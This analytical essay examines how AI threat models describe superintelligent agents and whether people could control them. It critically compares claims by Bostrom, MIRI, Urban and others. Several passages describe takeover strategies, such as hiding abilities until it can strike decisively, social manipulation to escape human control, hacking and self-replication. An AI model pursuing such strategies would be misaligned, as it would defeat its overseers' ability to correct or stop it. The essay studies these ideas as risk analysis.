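# How threat models describe a superintelligent agent, and what this implies for human control

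## What is a superintelligent agent, and what would it mean to control one?

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. Its precursor is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as one typical person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes AGI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations within the next decade.

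Some writers argue that a superintelligent system could disempower or kill humanity and that nobody could stop it. Their arguments usually depend on how they describe the system, including what it knows, what it can do, and how hard it would be to destroy. Critics reply that these descriptions often assume the conclusion by defining the system as one that people cannot defeat. Judging this dispute requires a handful of concepts, several of which are used loosely in the literature.

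### Threat models and agents

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with what abilities, and by what route. In cybersecurity, the term implies an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids it for AI in general because some harms have no clear attacker. The term fits superintelligence well enough, since the system itself is the attacker.

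Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's work on how a space mission could go wrong, which looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to show that any of them will happen. A threat model for future AI also has to make claims about a world nobody has seen. Bales notes that a writer can either argue for those claims or assume them, and that if they are assumed, the conclusion holds only if the future matches the assumptions. Bales openly assumes, among other things, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that no AI pursues insatiable goals. Threat models centred on a superintelligent agent often assume the opposite on both points, so a reader needs to know whether the author has argued for the agent's powers or only assumed them.

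Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Shah asks that both use the same notion of powerful AI, and adds that compelling examples do not yet exist. Under this requirement, a threat model cannot derive one sort of system from present training methods and then, in its risk model, assume the system has abilities that nobody has shown those methods to produce.

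An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out the version that economists and game theorists use. The agent holds beliefs about the world in the form of probabilities, updates them by Bayes's rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

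where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is how much it values that outcome. The formula is a convenient way to sort the claims that writers make. To call an agent nearly omniscient is to make a claim about P, namely that its probabilities are almost always right. To call it nearly omnipotent is to make a claim about the set of actions open to it. Hostility is a matter of U. Nothing in the definition of an agent requires accurate beliefs or powerful actions, so a threat model has to supply both from somewhere else.

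Real systems fit the formula only roughly. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. The index instead uses four properties that such systems show to a significant degree: they accomplish a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. Agents in this looser sense already exist, and their goals need not come from a person. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site. According to *Math for AI safety*, that goal came from another AI agent.

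A superintelligence need not be an agent, since a system could be extremely intelligent but have no preferences and no means of acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI poses the kind of danger that threat models describe only if it combines intelligence with goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned the statistical pattern of human text is not goal-directed, although developers typically add goal-directedness in later training.

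### Three definitions of superintelligence

The oldest of the well-known definitions comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models this loop mathematically and also allows for milder outcomes, including a speed-up of progress and gains that quickly fizzle out. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition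 that people who repeat the argument tend to drop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the later debate much of its vocabulary. It counts a mind as superintelligent if its cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is a little weaker than Good's "all", and "greatly" doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The main requirement is breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

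Genewein and colleagues set a much higher and more specific bar. They define an ASI as a system that, across virtually all domains of human activity, reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Each group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because a large enough group with modern tools might first build an ASI and let it solve the problem, in which case no machine could ever count as superhuman. Even spectacular results in one area do not meet this standard. The same study lists a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about quantum computing, among the results AI runs have already produced, yet it still treats current models as superhuman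 in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

All three definitions compare the machine with people, but Good's requires it to outperform any individual, while DeepMind's requires it to outperform an organisation. A system that could outthink every person alive but not a well-run research institute would be superintelligent by Good's definition and not by DeepMind's. This difference matters for control because the defenders in any serious conflict would be governments, companies and armies with their own computers. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that people perform better with better tools, which is another reason they fix a date for the human comparison.

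None of the three mentions unlimited power or knowledge. Each compares how well a system performs intellectual tasks with how well humans do, which leaves open how close the system comes to the best possible performance and what physical resources it has. People already perform some tasks as well as possible. For example, a careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues say that ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with nanobots. They do describe a theoretical endpoint, Universal AI, which is an agent with the best possible average score over all tasks that a computer could pose, but no computer can run it and real machines can only approximate it. A system that reliably outperforms large corporations still has limits, but they may be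 far above ours.

### From capability to domination

Definitions of superintelligence concern capability, which is how well a system performs tasks. A catastrophe scenario also requires power, which is how far the system can change the world against opposition. Bostrom connects the two with the *decisive strategic advantage*, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, presents his argument as a series of propositions: a machine undergoes an intelligence explosion, the explosion probably gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and the advantage lets it determine the fate of humanity. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. If that is right, it is hard to say how much advantage a given amount of intelligence would provide.

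Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that wiped out civilisation and was destroyed with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, but the catastrophe would be just as great. A threat model therefore need not include world domination, and the agent in one that doesn't may not have to be as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also describes a school of thought in which advanced AI leads to new weapons that could give the advantage to a state rather than an AI.

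### What control would mean

In this debate, controllability usually means whether people can direct, correct or stop a system when it matters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

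Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this is the wrong starting point. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, people ultimately care about things like their food supply or their friendships, and the behaviour of machines matters only as it affects those things. On this view, people might keep control of what they value without commanding every AI. They could also lose it to AI far below superintelligence that disrupts their lives without taking charge of anything. The wider definition is useful for judging outcomes, but the argument about superintelligent agents mostly concerns the narrower question of whether people can direct or stop the machine.

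Even that narrower question has several readings. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops sensibly, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and drives to the first rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

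The passenger decides less and less along this series, and by the end, as Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, because those who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders and those who hand it over are at the AI's mercy. This conclusion depends on a demanding standard. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety does not count when human survival is at stake. Someone who would accept a car that usually understands its passenger and always obeys a second order to stop has more options between the extremes. What a writer means by calling superintelligence uncontrollable therefore depends on which kind of control they have in mind and how close to perfect it would have to be.

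Proposals for keeping control either limit what a system can do (capability control) or make its goals acceptable to people (alignment, which Bostrom calls "motivation selection"). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's catalogue of both and also offers a proof that strict containment is impossible. Capability control includes boxing (physical or informational confinement), stunting (inferior hardware or data), tripwires that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous, and incentives that make it depend on rewards under human control. To align a system, developers might program in ethical principles, teach it to stay within certain constraints, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules, or add intelligence to something already benign, such as a human brain. Boxing fails if the system is strong or clever enough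 to get out, so whether it works depends directly on the system's powers. A badly chosen goal can fail even if the box holds. In the paper's example, a machine told to maximise happiness destroys all life and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts because this is more efficient.

Preventing a disaster is also different from recovering after one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology that covers both, under which control is lost when operators can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or can no longer return the system to an earlier safe state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme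 on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. Where recovery is extremely costly, people need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. Where recovery is impossible, such plans don't help, and the only useful work is to strengthen infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that fewer situations become unrecoverable. An argument that doom is certain must therefore show both that nobody could prevent a first attack and that nobody could survive and reverse it.

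### The argument in steps

Most arguments that a superintelligent agent would be beyond human control share a common form:

1. The agent has certain powers, such as superhuman prediction, persuasion or weapons design.
2. Those powers exceed any defence that people could mount.
3. The agent's goals conflict with ours.
4. Therefore people cannot prevent a catastrophe.

The usual argument for step 3 is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any final goal will find it useful to acquire resources and preserve themselves. This can bring them into conflict with people who need the same resources or might switch them off. Others reply that developers choose how to train a system and may give it goals that never lead to serious conflict.

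The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives conditions for a control problem. Two of them resemble steps 2 and 3, namely that the AI is more powerful than whoever activates it and that the two have different interests. Gans also requires that the AI do best with more resources than are held by agents no stronger than its activator. An AI that had strange goals but needed few resources would not meet this last condition.

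The following chapters deal mainly with steps 1 and 2, the agent's powers and the defences against them. Writers describe these powers very differently, from Bostrom's list of "superpowers" to the ability to do more or less anything. If a writer stipulates that the agent can do anything, step 2 follows immediately, but the conclusion applies only to an agent that nobody has reason to expect. If the powers are great but finite, step 2 requires evidence comparing what the agent could do with its time and resources against what organised defenders could do with theirs, including their own AI systems.

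## Which powers do writers say it would have?

Claims about what a superintelligent agent could do fall into three grades of strength. A *comparative* claim holds that the agent would be better than people at something. A *sufficient* claim holds that it would have enough ability to defeat us. An *unlimited* claim holds that it could do anything possible. In chess, "this program plays better than any human" is a comparative claim, and "it will beat the world champion from the usual starting position" is a sufficient one. "It can win from any position" is an unlimited claim, and it is false because nobody can checkmate with a lone king.

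The comparative claim can be true while the sufficient claim is false, since a slightly better player still loses some games. A sufficient claim also depends on the opponent and the starting position, so it needs the most evidence. Many texts on superintelligence make claims of more than one grade, sometimes within a page.

### Bostrom's three forms and six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superhuman. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book that year, summarises them in *Superintelligence 5*.

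A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, which it might partly offset by being very small or working in a virtual environment. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and improves when it gains members or better organisation. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

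These forms would be good at different tasks. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom says that the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others.

Bostrom claims that machines could become much more intelligent than any biological creature, but he does not claim to know how intelligent they could become. His reasons mostly concern hardware and software. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and they don't have to fit inside a skull. Developers can edit software easily and copy it as often as they like, and some kinds of AI could share memories. On durability, he claims only that machine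 parts could be more reliable and last longer than biological ones, and that a program can have copies.

A later chapter asks which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers", which Grace lists in *Superintelligence 8*:

- **Intelligence amplification** is the ability to make itself more intelligent, which could give it the other five.
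- **Strategising** is the ability to plan for distant goals and overcome opposition.
- **Social manipulation** is the ability to win support, talk its way out of human control and get people to act as it wants.
- **Hacking** is the ability to break into computer systems, whether to escape or to steal money, hardware and infrastructure.
- **Technology research** is the ability to invent things such as weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft.
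- **Economic productivity** is the ability to earn the money that the rest of the plan requires.

Bostrom counts a machine's skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Because this standard compares the machine with everybody at once, meeting it comes close to guaranteeing success, but some tasks would still be impossible. For example, a hacker better than all the world's security engineers put together could not remotely break into a computer that has no connection to anything.

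The definition also leaves open whether any AI will ever have such a skill. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. During the resulting intelligence explosion, it "perhaps" develops the superpowers it lacked, according to Grace's summary. The claim about power thus depends heavily on that explosion. It also depends on the assumption that more intelligence brings more power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes in a review that Grace quotes.

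Bostrom's largest numbers come from space colonisation, which could give a civilisation enough matter and energy for at least about 10<sup>85</sup> computational operations. These numbers have little to do with superintelligence, because Bostrom thinks human intelligence would already be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, provided that the civilisation was patient, careful, internally coordinated and free of opponents. The main requirements are a great deal of time and no rivals, but an AI at the start of a conflict with humanity would have rivals.

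### Yudkowsky and MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, claims that a superintelligence could infer a great deal about physics from a few video frames of a falling apple.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of "lethalities" that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, makes more direct claims about winning a conflict. On knowledge, Yudkowsky says that a much smarter system could learn from less evidence than people need. He says there are "theoretical upper bounds" on this, but they "seem very high". He also says that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a reasonable channel for influencing the world could easily bootstrap itself to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". This claim is about durability as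 well as power, because people could not stop such a system by cutting off its electricity.

The word "sufficiently" makes the claim hard to test. If a very intelligent system failed to become overpowering, a defender could reply that it was not intelligent enough. The claim is informative only if somebody says roughly how much intelligence would be enough. Yudkowsky mainly supports the claim with an argument about what technology the laws of physics allow. That argument does not address how intelligent a system would have to be to build the technology.

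Yudkowsky also writes in the list that people should expect to be defeated by "magic", a word that critics could easily take to mean unlimited power. He compares it to showing thirteenth-century people a correct design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical regularities they don't know about. People understand their own minds poorly, so a superintelligence might manipulate them in ways they could watch without understanding. The claim is about complicated domains that people understand badly. Some tasks have a skill ceiling, beyond which more intelligence no longer improves results, and Yudkowsky concedes that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at noughts and crosses. Our ignorance of the mind is a reason to think that it has unknown weaknesses, but not evidence of how serious they are.

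Yudkowsky comes closest to claiming unlimited power near the end, where he forecasts that self-replicating probes will spread out from Earth and convert "all reachable galaxies" into something of no value. Even these probes have limits, since they travel at "near-lightspeed" and can reach only some of the universe. An AI might also do this long after it had won, and it would not need this power to win.

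MIRI's 2025 introduction *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". This goes further than the definitions by Good, Bostrom and Google DeepMind, which compare intellectual performance. A system that meets MIRI's definition has substantially greater military capacity than humanity, so the definition already contains much of the argument that it would win a war. A proponent would still need to show that someone could build such a system.

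MIRI argues separately that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be powerful. As a "minimum floor on capabilities", it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, each would have 10,000 weeks of thinking time, or about 192 years. MIRI rounds this up and says that the ASI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week, and would then defeat us for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

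MIRI qualifies the comparison by noting that new technologies usually need testing. A civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster therefore can't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let you finish your shopping a hundred times sooner. The two hundred years is thinking time, and actual progress could amount to much less than two hundred years' worth. MIRI expects the nation to reduce the delay by running simulations and building very small machines, which can carry out experiments quickly. It does not estimate how much delay would remain, although the comparison with an eleventh-century army depends on this.

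According to the same essay, an ASI would hide its abilities, or make itself indispensable, until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, and "only one of them needs to work". These are claims that an ASI would have enough power to take over, not that it would be impossible to destroy. It would be hard to switch off because people didn't know it was dangerous or had come to depend on it.

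*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, claims in its title that building a superintelligence would be sufficient to kill everyone. It describes a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and almost every way of steering events towards a goal, at least where there is room to do much better than people. That condition again allows for limits on how well some tasks can be done. In the book's main scenario, a fictional AI called Sable hides for some time and relies on human helpers until it can manage without them, which an all-powerful being would have no reason to do.

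### Popular and industry accounts

*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015) brought Bostrom's ideas to a large audience through the blog Wait But Why. Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees a short way below humans. A chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but can't grasp that anyone built it. A machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, and one near the top would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. In an intelligence explosion, the machine might climb each further step in hours, and eventually four steps every second.

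Urban concludes that such a machine could arrange every atom in the world as it liked, and that its arrival would mean "an omnipotent God on Earth". His staircase analogy does not support a claim of unlimited power. Chimpanzees cannot understand the engineers who build skyscrapers, but those engineers still depend on the strength of steel and have to wait for concrete to set. A machine could likewise be far beyond our understanding and still face limits.

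*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction that draws loosely on Bostrom's book, explains how self-improvement could seem to lead to unlimited intelligence. It imagines an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research after nine days, with each later breakthrough taking about a tenth less time than the one before. The waiting times then add up to

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days.

On paper, an AI that starts on 1 January is making a breakthrough every second by 29 March, and infinitely many fit into three months. This assumes that each breakthrough speeds up the next by the same proportion, even after the AI has used up the easy improvements. According to the FAQ, the process would stop at some physical limit, but the AI would still dominate us about as completely as we dominate lions. The FAQ also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said superintelligent AI would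 be "something approaching absolute power".

Elon Musk made the best-known claim about durability in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. He said that evil human dictators at least die eventually, whereas an AI would live forever and could become an "immortal dictator" that we could never escape. He also warned in the film that a company or small group with "godlike digital superintelligence" could take over the world. Musk sets no limit on the AI's durability. He goes from the fact that software does not age to the conclusion that nobody could ever get rid of it, although people delete software all the time.

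Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more modest version of powerful AI in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could run as millions of copies, and would work perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. Amodei also lists things that would slow it down, such as the time experiments take, a shortage of data and the laws of physics.

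These claims are comparative. A later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes such a country in almost the same way, but says its abilities would give it a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. As MIRI notes, Anthropic also once described a risk level defined partly by an AI's ability to avoid "being shut down in the real world indefinitely", and Amodei said in an interview that AI might reach this level between 2025 and 2028.

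*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defines AGI as a system "capable of learning anything that could be learned". This sets no limit on what the system could know and is much more demanding than the usual meaning of AGI. The paper then equates AGI with superintelligence and concludes "from definitions" that the change from one to the other must be sudden, but a definition cannot settle how quickly engineers or machines will make progress. Its conclusion about danger depends on a much weaker claim, that an AI would only have to be "superior to humans in a few strategic domains".

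The table gives the strongest claim that each writer makes in each column.

| Writer | Knowledge | Power | Durability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice | Superpowers exceed the rest of civilisation combined | Longer-lasting parts and as many copies as needed | Comparative, close to sufficient |
| MIRI (Yudkowsky's list) | Learns from less evidence, with limits that "seem very high" | "Overpowering capabilities" | Does not need human infrastructure | Sufficient |
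| MIRI (introduction) | Thinks at least 10,000 times faster than people | Wins as a modern army would against a medieval one | Stays hidden or indispensable until it strikes | Sufficient |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Better at almost all prediction where there is room to improve | Everyone dies | Hides until it no longer needs people | Sufficient |
| Urban | Beyond human comprehension | "An omnipotent God on Earth" | No separate claim | Unlimited |
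| *Superintelligence FAQ* | As far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a "village idiot" | Dominates us as we dominate lions | Might copy itself onto every computer | Sufficient |
| Musk (2018) | No specific claim | Lets its owners take over the world | "Immortal dictator" | Unlimited for durability, sufficient for power |
| Amodei (2024, 2026) | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Fairly good chance of taking over the world | Millions of copies | Comparative in 2024, sufficient in 2026 |
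| Yampolskiy | Can learn anything learnable | Needs superiority in only a few domains | No specific claim | Unlimited for knowledge, sufficient for power |

### Does the argument assume a god?

Critics often say that arguments for existential risk assume a machine with the powers of a god. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a political version of this charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. According to its subtitle, today's tech "prophets" claim that "God-like artificial superintelligence is inevitable" and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. O'Sullivan argues that this story benefits the people who tell it. It presents the heads of AI companies as reluctant guardians who need huge investments and little regulation, and it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

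O'Sullivan's main examples are Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The charge fits Musk, who used the word "godlike" and later founded an AI company. It fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI makes some of the strongest claims in the table but sells no AI models and wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide. O'Sullivan also describes superintelligence in mostly comparative terms, as a mind that surpasses human cognition in every domain and can improve itself. A story can serve a company's interests and still be true, so the political argument doesn't show whether an AI would need godlike powers to defeat us.

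In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writes that believers in an intelligence explosion expect a "godlike intellectual power that would be able to solve any problem". Heylighen argues that computation alone is unlikely to provide the "near-omniscient power assumed in existential-risk scenarios".

One of Heylighen's reasons is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A chess game with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, burrowing rodents and an endless list of other obstacles, and then for all the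 ways its countermeasures might interfere with one another.

This is a good objection if the agent has to consider every possibility. But chess programs beat every human without checking 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they concentrate on promising moves. Heylighen acknowledges that such shortcuts exist, and explains that language models avoid the explosion by going straight to plausible next steps. The objection therefore refutes unlimited claims but not sufficient ones. MIRI's argument requires an AI to find one plan that works, and the AI would have to overcome only the obstacles to that plan.

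Heylighen's other reason applies more widely. Reliable information about things like markets, politics and the weather is scarce, so more reasoning may soon stop improving predictions. If so, even a sufficient claim could fail, because the nation of fast scientists might gain little from much of its extra thinking time.

Heylighen also misdescribes part of the opposing view by saying, in a passage citing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the scenario assumes the AI will already have achieved all its instrumental goals, including superhuman power. MIRI's introduction gives reasons to expect that power, namely computing speed and technological innovation, so even if its argument is weak, it isn't circular.

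Some texts do fit the charge, most clearly Urban's essay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, also fits. It says that a true superintelligence might escape control by "predicting and neutralizing any attempt to limit it", and that an "unbounded intelligence" with a badly specified goal could devastate humanity. Neutralising *any* attempt would require something close to omniscience.

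Claims can also become stronger when one writer summarises another. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, credits Bostrom with first attributing a "technological omnipotence" to ASI that would be "neither narrow or limited". Uyar's evidence is Bostrom's much weaker suggestion that an ASI would rapidly improve its technical, social and psychological skills. Uyar's own view is that ASI "cannot possess" unlimited power. Uyar worries that people will come to regard ASI as infallible and stop questioning its decisions, as some believers do with a god, and this could happen even with a machine that had no godlike powers.

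Academic papers on existential risk have a somewhat different weakness. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, but the descriptions of AI were often too human rather than too divine. Some authors treated AI as a rival to people in contests such as board games, while others expected it to become conscious or aware of its own mortality. The review covered only papers in two academic databases, so it is weak evidence about blogs and books, where most of the texts in the table appeared.

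The most detailed arguments therefore do not openly claim unlimited powers, and the charge that they do is stronger as a complaint about how people use them. MIRI sets a minimum for the machine's abilities but no maximum, and says that we could imagine a hundred new ways for it to attack us without having "scratched the surface". The *Superintelligence FAQ* suggests that an AI might hypnotise people with a strange pattern of hums. It admits that this sounds silly, but says we should "expect the unexpected" from something so intelligent. Someone who answers every proposed defence in this way is no longer claiming only that the AI would be powerful enough, but that its powers are unlimited, because no defence could ever count against the claim.

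## How much could it know and predict?

Few writers openly claim that a superintelligent agent would be nearly omniscient, but some takeover stories don't work unless it is. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) retells one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the keeper's next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to know how each person in the chain would react.

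Near-omniscience includes inferring from evidence how the world is and predicting what will happen next. An agent could be excellent at inference and still predict badly, because the future may depend on details too small for anyone to measure.

### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* makes the boldest claim about inference. Most of it is a short story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. People notice stars brightening and dimming, one per second, and work out that the flickers encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. The next picture comes ten years later. By the third, physicists have a decent theory of the foreign universe the pictures come from. Much later they discover that the senders are slow and not very bright. They get onto the senders' internet and build nanomachines in the senders' world, all within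 what the senders experience as three days.

In the story, the humans stand for a superintelligence and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not consider the theory the most likely one, but the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If it also saw a bent blade of grass, it might guess the theory from the first frame.

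The essay also gives upper bounds on learning, which Yudkowsky considers very high. On average, one extra bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by their probability), and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. Even so, a single uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits. If each bit halved the possibilities, one image could pick out a single theory from 2<sup>7,000,000</sup>. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that nobody will ever come close to using data this well, but he doesn't trust himself to set limits for a superintelligence.

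The number of bits is therefore not the problem. The problem is whether they bear on the question, as Bayes's rule makes clear when it compares two theories, A and B:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. This is true however intelligent the agent is and however many more frames of the same kind it sees.

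In the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that an AI could learn a lot from the first few frames of a video of the apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could work out that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would show that it is accelerating. Further frames would quickly become less useful, and frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

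Newton's theory of gravity holds that all masses attract one another, and a webcam cannot show this. Take titotal's example of two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration:

a = F / m = (2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup>) / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> m/s².

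The post gives an acceleration of 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> m/s², about ten times too low, apparently because titotal forgot to divide by 0.1. At the correct acceleration, if nothing else acted on the apples, each would drift about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. They would collide after about 1.2 days, not five as the post says.

titotal's conclusion stands all the same. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the pull of the other apple. And three frames of ordinary video last less than a tenth of a second, in which time gravity would move each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

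If anything, a video of two falling apples is evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. The apples accelerate downwards at the same rate despite their slightly different masses, and they don't approach each other. To explain this with Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than either apple lies out of view, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

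People used purpose-built equipment to tell these theories apart. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish used a 160 kg weight, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence favouring general relativity over Newton was even subtler. It included the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that doesn't include general relativity, so an AI that deduced the theory from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

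Yudkowsky could reply that he only said the AI would consider the theory, which is plausible. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box couldn't tell whether it was accelerating or at rest on the ground, so the spaceship hypothesis might well lead an AI to general relativity. But if the evidence doesn't favour a theory over its rivals, the AI can't rely on that theory to build anything. Even the humans in the story need more than pictures. They read the senders' physics papers and learn from the senders' experiments before acting, and they have the senders' laboratories make proteins for them.

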